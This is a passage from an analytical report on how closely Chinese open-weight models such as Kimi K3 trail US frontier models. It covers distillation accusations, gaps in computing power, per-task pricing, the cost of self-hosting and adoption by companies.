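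scaling01 looked for indirect signs in the speed of progress. Chinese models have been gaining on the Artificial Analysis index faster than US ones since some time between August and October 2025, even though US companies have more computing power, data and staff. Tuning could explain this, and so could distillation. But scaling01 also lists innocent explanations, including that it is easier to follow a known path and that the analysis had picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

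### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to respond in the same way. In the strict sense, distillation means training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which an outside customer usually can't see. Most of the current dispute is about the looser method of training on the teacher's written answers. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work.

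Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil companies' models for research. Distillation is controversial when it is done on a large scale, in secret and against the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

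Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, so the Claude data could be enough to be useful. The results for DeepSeek-R1 show what the smaller model, called the student, gains and loses. The students are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

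| Model | Size | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation can make the lag on a particular benchmark look shorter than the lag in general ability. Every student model scores below the teacher on all three tests. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA Diamond, so it would seem to have almost caught up if it were judged only on MATH.

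A model that only imitates another has no obvious way to surpass it. Epoch AI argues that to go further, a company has to let the model learn from its own trial and error on many kinds of task, which requires more computing power and a large collection of training exercises. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, likewise says heavy reliance on distillation limits how capable a Chinese model can become. But a company can distil first and then do its own training, so distillation doesn't rule out overtaking, and may even help by letting the company start closer to the frontier.

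### The US accusation against Moonshot

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A) that accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that these campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

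According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the US intelligence advisory alleges that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". Moonshot supposedly used such data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the last stages of training. CyberScoop reports that the agencies list 18 US models that Moonshot distilled for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the alleged methods, which include routing requests through resellers that remove identifying data and asking a model to write out the hidden reasoning behind its answers.

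Mozilla calls the claim about Fable 5 "asserted, and unshown" in its report, according to Tom's Hardware. That is fair, since outsiders can't check the accusation, but Mozilla has an interest in defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which pressed for the investigation, have the opposite interest. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. In July, responding to an earlier US accusation against Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that distillation is widespread in both countries.

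The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and withdrew it for 19 of those days because of the export order. That left about 18 days when Moonshot could have collected data from it. That data might have been enough to improve the final stages of training, but Moonshot can't have built the underlying 2.8-trillion-parameter model on it. Moonshot could have collected data from older Claude and GPT models for much longer.

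Independent commentators differ mainly in how much they emphasize distillation from US models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that it made at most a relatively small contribution, and credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods well. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably including Fable 5, but says this is "nothing close to the whole story."

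Even if the accusation is entirely true, it doesn't make the measured lag wrong, because abilities gained through distillation still count, except where they amount to doing well on familiar tests. The accusation matters more for how long the lag will stay short. If US companies managed to block distillation, Chinese developers would lose some of the help that keeps them close. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the collected data less useful but could also give worse answers to ordinary customers mistaken for distillers.

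### Computing power

Training and testing AI models takes a lot of computing power, and the US lead in computing power is much larger than a four-month lag suggests. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Epoch considers whether a poorer company could make up for this by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or training on their models' outputs. To close the gap, a method has to help the poorer company more than the richer one.

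Invention probably doesn't help Chinese labs close the gap. DeepSeek has produced important techniques for saving computing power, but testing new ideas takes a lot of it, and some ideas only help in very large models. The richest companies can also hire more of the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

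Companies can copy new methods quickly. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, several companies had their own, sometimes trained with several times less computing power. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which Epoch assumes might take three months. That alone would produce a lag close to the one Mozilla found. Richer companies can copy too, most easily from developers that publish their weights.

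Distillation is the most promising of the three because it helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch guesses from patchy evidence that it could cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. If it cut the requirement fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still need two and a half times as much as it has.

Moonshot has nevertheless come close to OpenAI with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower on the ECI. The comparison covers one model from each company and leaves out the experiments that preceded each final training run, which usually cost more than the run itself. Still, it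 shows that a developer with far less computing power need not be years behind.

Epoch tentatively attributes the steady lag to a roughly constant overall gap in computing power. It thought the lag was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because US companies are building much larger data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. Smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and better Chinese chips would help shorten the lag.

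US companies have two further advantages that could grow. Gradient Flow points out that people around the world use these companies' models for demanding work, and the failures they encounter become training material for the next model. Epoch says that companies with the best models and the most computing power can use AI to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

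The lag may also depend on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. scaling01 dates the start of the agent era to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If that is right, Mozilla measured the lag about nine months into the cycle, after followers had time to catch up, and the next breakthrough would probably lengthen the lag again.

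## How much cheaper the Chinese models are to use

Many customers would accept a model a few months behind if it cost much less. Kimi K3's list price is 30% of Claude Fable 5's and apparently 60% of Claude Opus 5's, which explains both of Mozilla's price claims. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model uses, so Kimi K3's can be much closer to a closed model's. Some smaller Chinese models cost a small fraction of what any of these three do.

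### List prices

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. The output includes the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Input that the model has recently read costs only $0.30, because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the same text, a technique called caching. The Decoder listed these prices in July, in dollars per million tokens:

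| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |

Kimi K3 costs 30% as much per token as Fable 5 for all three kinds of token, so the ratio is the same for any mix of them.

Mozilla's 60% figure implies that the closed leader, Opus 5, cost about $5 for input and $25 for output. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, seems to have cost the same, since Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) puts Kimi K3's price 40% below that of Opus 4.8. If so, Anthropic kept the price the same when it released the stronger model.

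Kimi K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Its output cost nearly four times as much as Kimi K2.6's, and it was priced the same as Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range American model that The Decoder considers less capable.

### How token use changes the cost of a task

The basic formula for the cost of a task is

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens to finish a task. The task costs $1.00, half for input and half for output. Kimi K3, at $3 and $15, would cost $0.60 for the same number of tokens. But if it wrote 50,000 output tokens, it would cost $1.05. The two models would cost the same if Kimi K3 wrote about 47,000 output tokens, 2.3 times as many as the closed model.

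For agents, reading often costs more than writing. After each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, including the results of earlier steps. If every turn adds k tokens, then over n turns the model reads

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. Twice as many turns therefore means about four times as much reading. Caching makes most of that reading 90% cheaper, but a model that needs more turns can still lose a large price advantage.

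Artificial Analysis combines the three prices into one by assuming that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. With that mix, Kimi K3 costs $2.31 per million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol $4.35 and Fable 5 $7.70. Opus 4.8 would cost $3.85 if it had the usual 90% discount for cached input.

### What a finished task costs

Artificial Analysis also records how much each model costs per task on the tests in its Intelligence Index. In July, it put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, with a score of 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The closed models in the table below scored within four points of that. The figure for Opus 5 comes from *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

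| Closed model | Index score | Cost per task | Kimi K3's blended price as a share | Kimi K3's cost per task as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | 53% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 | 60% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | 30% | 34% |

By this measure, Kimi K3 cost less than half as much per task as Opus 5, a better deal than Mozilla's 60% suggests. It cost only ten cents less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points lower. Mozilla didn't make the comparison with Sol, which is the least favourable to Kimi K3 of the four.

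The two shares also give a rough idea of token use. If all the models had the same mix of tokens, Kimi K3 used about 70% more of them than Sol and 14% more than Fable 5, but fewer than either Opus model. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* said that Kimi K3 "burns through crazy amounts of tokens compared to US counterparts". That is a fair comparison with Sol, but not with Anthropic's models. Kimi K3 also wrote 21% fewer tokens than Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 on the same tests.

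OpenAI then cut Sol's price, around the time Mozilla published its September edition. By 9 September it was $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If Sol's token use stayed the same, its cost per task fell to between $0.69 and $0.83, depending on the mix of input and output. Kimi K3 would then have been both more expensive and weaker than Sol.

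In July, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on the long office tasks in AA-Briefcase. Kimi K3 averaged $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as Kimi K2.6. Its output, about 120,000 tokens per task, cost only $1.80, so most of the bill was for input. It took 83 turns on average, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. If each turn added the same amount of text, Kimi K3 would have processed 2.7 times as many input tokens as Sol. At July's prices for cached input, those tokens would have cost about 60% more than Sol's.

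Kimi K3 also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. This may not matter for work that runs overnight, but if an employee is waiting for the result, the delay could easily cost more than the tokens.

### The cheaper Chinese models

The price advantage of Chinese models is clearest among those that score below Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task on the Intelligence Index and scored 51, six points below Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, about one seventieth as much as Fable 5, and scored 44.

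Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one harness for all models. GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by roughly four points, but each test cost less than a fifth as much, according to Tom's Hardware. The saving was similar on the Intelligence Index, where GLM-5.2 cost 18% as much as Opus 4.8.

This comparison is probably the basis for the claim in the full title of *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois* that Chinese open-weight models cost about a fifth as much as closed American ones. That saving does not apply to Kimi K3, the model behind Mozilla's three-point gap. Kimi K3 costs about half as much per task as the leader, while a model that costs about a sixth as much is ten points behind.

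The 31 July version of DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model scored 50 at roughly $0.028 per task, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. That was almost as good as GLM-5.2 for less than a tenth of the cost. Willison thought it might be the best value of any model at the time.

Some closed American models are also cheap. In July, Artificial Analysis recorded costs of $0.21 per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.26 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, all slightly cheaper than GLM-5.2. American companies had matched the price of one of the best Chinese models within a week or so, but they had not matched DeepSeek's.

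Prices also differ widely among the leading closed models, even those from the same company. On Cursor's coding test, CursorBench, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 70% of tasks at $8.23 each, while its Fable 5 solved 70.5% at about twice the price, $17.32 each, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

A cost per task counts failures as well as successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and someone spends an amount r checking each result, then the expected cost of one good result is

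(c + r) / p

This assumes that the buyer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds and that each attempt has the same chance of success. An attempt costs $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable 5. If they succeed 47% and 58% of the time, roughly the difference that METR-style curves imply for a task that takes a person eight hours, a good result costs $2.00 from Kimi K3 and $4.74 from Fable 5 without any checking. If checking each attempt costs $7, the price of seven minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, a good result costs about $17 from either model.

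The example is rough. An eight-hour task uses more tokens than an average index task, which widens the price difference, but its result also takes longer to check. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, which counts against the weaker model. The cheaper model is most clearly better when a program can check the results, or when the work is easy enough that both models nearly always succeed.

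### Why open-weight models are cheap

Companies that host the same open-weight model compete on price, while customers of a closed model have fewer sellers to choose from. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash and the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times.

The design of the models also helps make them cheaper to use. Many Chinese developers use a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and activates only a few for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 of these parts and uses 16 at a time. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion, or less than 4%, for each token. This reduces computation, although the whole model still has to be in memory.

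Competition between hosts has limits. At launch, Moonshot was the only company offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, so no other host could undercut it there. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement could keep large cloud companies from driving the price down.

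A cheaper host may also run the model less accurately, so buyers who choose a host by price alone may get worse performance than the model's benchmark scores suggest. Artificial Analysis launched an index in August to measure how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

### How prices have changed

Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. The 45-month period seems slightly too long, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than 42 months before Mozilla's data end. The July edition reported a similar fall, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, or 50-fold in three years.

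Business Standard says Mozilla credits much of the fall in prices to open models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024, which forced other companies to charge less. So customers who never used open models have also saved money.

These figures are for a fixed level of ability, and a customer who always wants the best model has seen no such fall. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in July, and GPT-6 Astra had the same list price in September, when it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the index. But Astra cost only about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1, evidently because OpenAI had made it use fewer tokens.

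On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek's models had been so cheap that they still cost much less than most competitors' models after the increase. Even if V4 Flash's entire cost per task had risen 4.6-fold, it would have been about 13 cents, a seventh of Kimi K3's. But the rise shows that buyers can't count on a developer's prices staying the same, although with open weights they can look for another host.

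In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai as the companies on its cost frontier, meaning that each had a model that cost less than every higher-scoring model. Moonshot was not on the list, although it had the joint-best open-weight model. DeepSeek was also missing, although its V4 Flash had been at the cheap end of the frontier in early August. DeepSeek may have dropped off because of its price rise, the harder tests in the new version of the index, or both.

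Moonshot then began selling a cheaper model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than Kimi K3, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in early November, making it open-weight. Anthropic charged five times as much for Fable 5.1 in October, at $10 for input and $50 for output, Inc. Russia reported. By list price, the discount was therefore larger in the autumn than when Mozilla measured it.

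The cost per task is harder to follow because the tests keep changing. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July and $2.00 on the version of the index used in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, though its list price did not change. On that version, Opus 5 cost $1.10 per task at its lowest effort setting. Lower settings usually reduce the score too, but a customer with simple work can use them to save money without changing supplier.

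In November, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46 and a cost of $3.68 per task, on a version of the index with much longer and harder tasks. The cost in July was 94 cents, but the increase does not reflect Moonshot's prices, which had fallen. On 17 November, two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, became the cheapest to use for much of the range of scores, even though Chinese list prices were lower.

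### Running a model on one's own hardware

All of these prices are for models that someone else hosts. A company that downloads the weights pays no fee per token, but has to buy or rent the machines and keep them in use.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes in a compressed format that uses about four and a half bits per parameter. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. All the weights must be in fast memory when the model runs, and each conversation needs additional memory.

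Estimates of the hardware needed to run Kimi K3 depend on the use. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines of that size for production traffic, according to Tom's Hardware. The eight-chip minimum is for loading the model and answering requests. Mozilla's configuration is for a service with many users and has 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A small company would normally own far less hardware than either setup requires.

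The cost per token then depends on how busy the hardware is. If the machines cost H dollars an hour and can write R tokens a second in total, and they are in use for a fraction u of the time, a million output tokens cost

H × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × R × u)

If a cluster costs $40 an hour and writes 1,500 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $7.41 in constant use, about half of Kimi K3's list price. If the cluster is busy a quarter of the time, they cost $29.63, about twice the list price. It breaks even at just under 50% use, excluding the cost of the staff who run it. A hosting company reaches that level more easily because it combines the traffic of many customers. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that nobody runs these models on their own devices, and that this makes hosting them a good business.

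Smaller models are more practical but further behind. Mozilla reports that the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU (a single AI chip) scores 40. It says these are ten and 23 points below the top, which implies a top score of about 63. Measured from Opus 5's 61, the gaps would be about eight and 21 points, still much larger than Kimi K3's three-point gap.

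Converting those scores into months gives a rough idea of how far self-hosted models trail the frontier. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 55, so a company with one server was at least four months behind on 1 September. On the same index, the hosted Kimi K3 was 2.8 months behind. The best model for one GPU scored lower than Kimi K2.6 had in June. Closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's level on Epoch AI's index by November 2025, so the one-GPU model was probably more than nine months behind. Although that estimate combines two indexes, it shows why Mozilla's four-month figure applies only to people who use the best open models through a host or own a very large cluster.

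A model nine months behind the frontier may be good enough for a company that sorts emails or extracts data from forms. If the company runs the model on its own hardware, its data also stay in-house. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small needs about 180 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single Nvidia B300 chip.

Stripe, the payments company, is Mozilla's example of a successful move to self-hosting. It cut the cost of running models by 73% with vLLM and handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the GPUs it used before, according to @IT. The reduction in GPUs suggests that Stripe was already running models on its own hardware. If so, much of the saving came from better serving software rather than from replacing a closed model.

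### What customers choose

Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026, according to @IT. Chinese open models' share of weekly traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to over 45% in April 2026. By September the marketplace was handling 25 trillion tokens a week, five times as many as six months earlier, according to Tech.eu.

Token counts can exaggerate a model's popularity, since one long coding session may use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. In June, the top five models by tokens were all open-weight, but closed models still led by requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place by weekly requests from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks.

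Closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. If open models had a third of the tokens then, customers paid about 12 times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. This is approximate, because the token and revenue figures don't cover exactly the same period. At the same price ratio, open models with half of the tokens would take only about 8% of the revenue. Their actual share is probably higher, because Kimi K3 costs far more than the models that dominated in 2025 and DeepSeek has raised its prices.

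Part of the difference also comes from what people use the models for. Customers can send large volumes of simple work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the rest. In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Open models were most popular in Greater China and East Asia, where 89% of developers used them, compared with 70% in Western Europe, according to UC Today.

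In that survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. But 51% of open-model users reached production with them, compared with 63% of closed-model users, so about 40% of all developers had open models in production and 45% had closed ones. The survey predates Kimi K3, so it can't show whether stronger models have changed this.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Chinese and US models together. In *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*, 杨 (2026) reports that DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote in early July that Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 together had outperformed Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 together in internal tests and had cost less. The company's routing service passes lower-level tasks to the Chinese model.

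The arithmetic explains the appeal. Suppose that Kimi K2.6 handles 80% of the tokens and Fable 5 the remaining 20%. On Artificial Analysis's mix, the average price is

0.8 × $0.70 + 0.2 × $7.70 = $2.10

per million tokens, just over a quarter of the price of using Fable 5 for everything and less than Opus 4.8 alone. Fable 5 would still account for almost three quarters of the bill. A company can therefore send most of its tokens to Chinese models and most of its money to an American one, which is the pattern OpenRouter's figures show.

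Some companies have saved enough to change their finances. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had a gross margin of about 50%, but the cost of AI models pushed it down to minus 50% by June, meaning Harvey spent $1.50 to deliver each dollar of revenue, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The margin turned positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3. Legal research was one of Kimi K3's weaker areas in Moonshot's published comparison, so being able to adapt the weights may have mattered as much as the price.

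Coinbase's chief executive says the cryptocurrency exchange halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM models, Inc. Russia reports. Other companies have cut their use of expensive models without necessarily switching to Chinese ones. Mozilla's July edition gives two examples, according to @IT. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, then set a monthly limit of $1,500 per employee for each tool. A division of Microsoft used up its annual AI budget within months and cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

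Krikorian told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. DeepSeek's models are more than 50 times cheaper than Fable 5, but Kimi K3 was only about three times cheaper. He told Ars Technica that Mozilla sees the decision to pay for a closed model as "workload-specific rather than organization-specific", and advised buyers to pay when the head start is worth it. This is sensible advice, and the House of Representatives has since found that several well-known American companies were already doing something similar.

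In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs, who began asking DoorDash about its use of Kimi in the summer, consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

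China could also restrict the supply of open weights. Since 16 October, it has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open weights. The rule doesn't affect weights already published by then, such as Kimi K3's. Moonshot still released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

If American companies had to give up Chinese models, they would keep some of the savings by switching to closed American models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about as much per task as GLM-5.2 did in July. Companies with simple, high-volume work would lose more, because no American model in that comparison came close to DeepSeek's price. Harvey would also have to find another model whose weights it could adapt.
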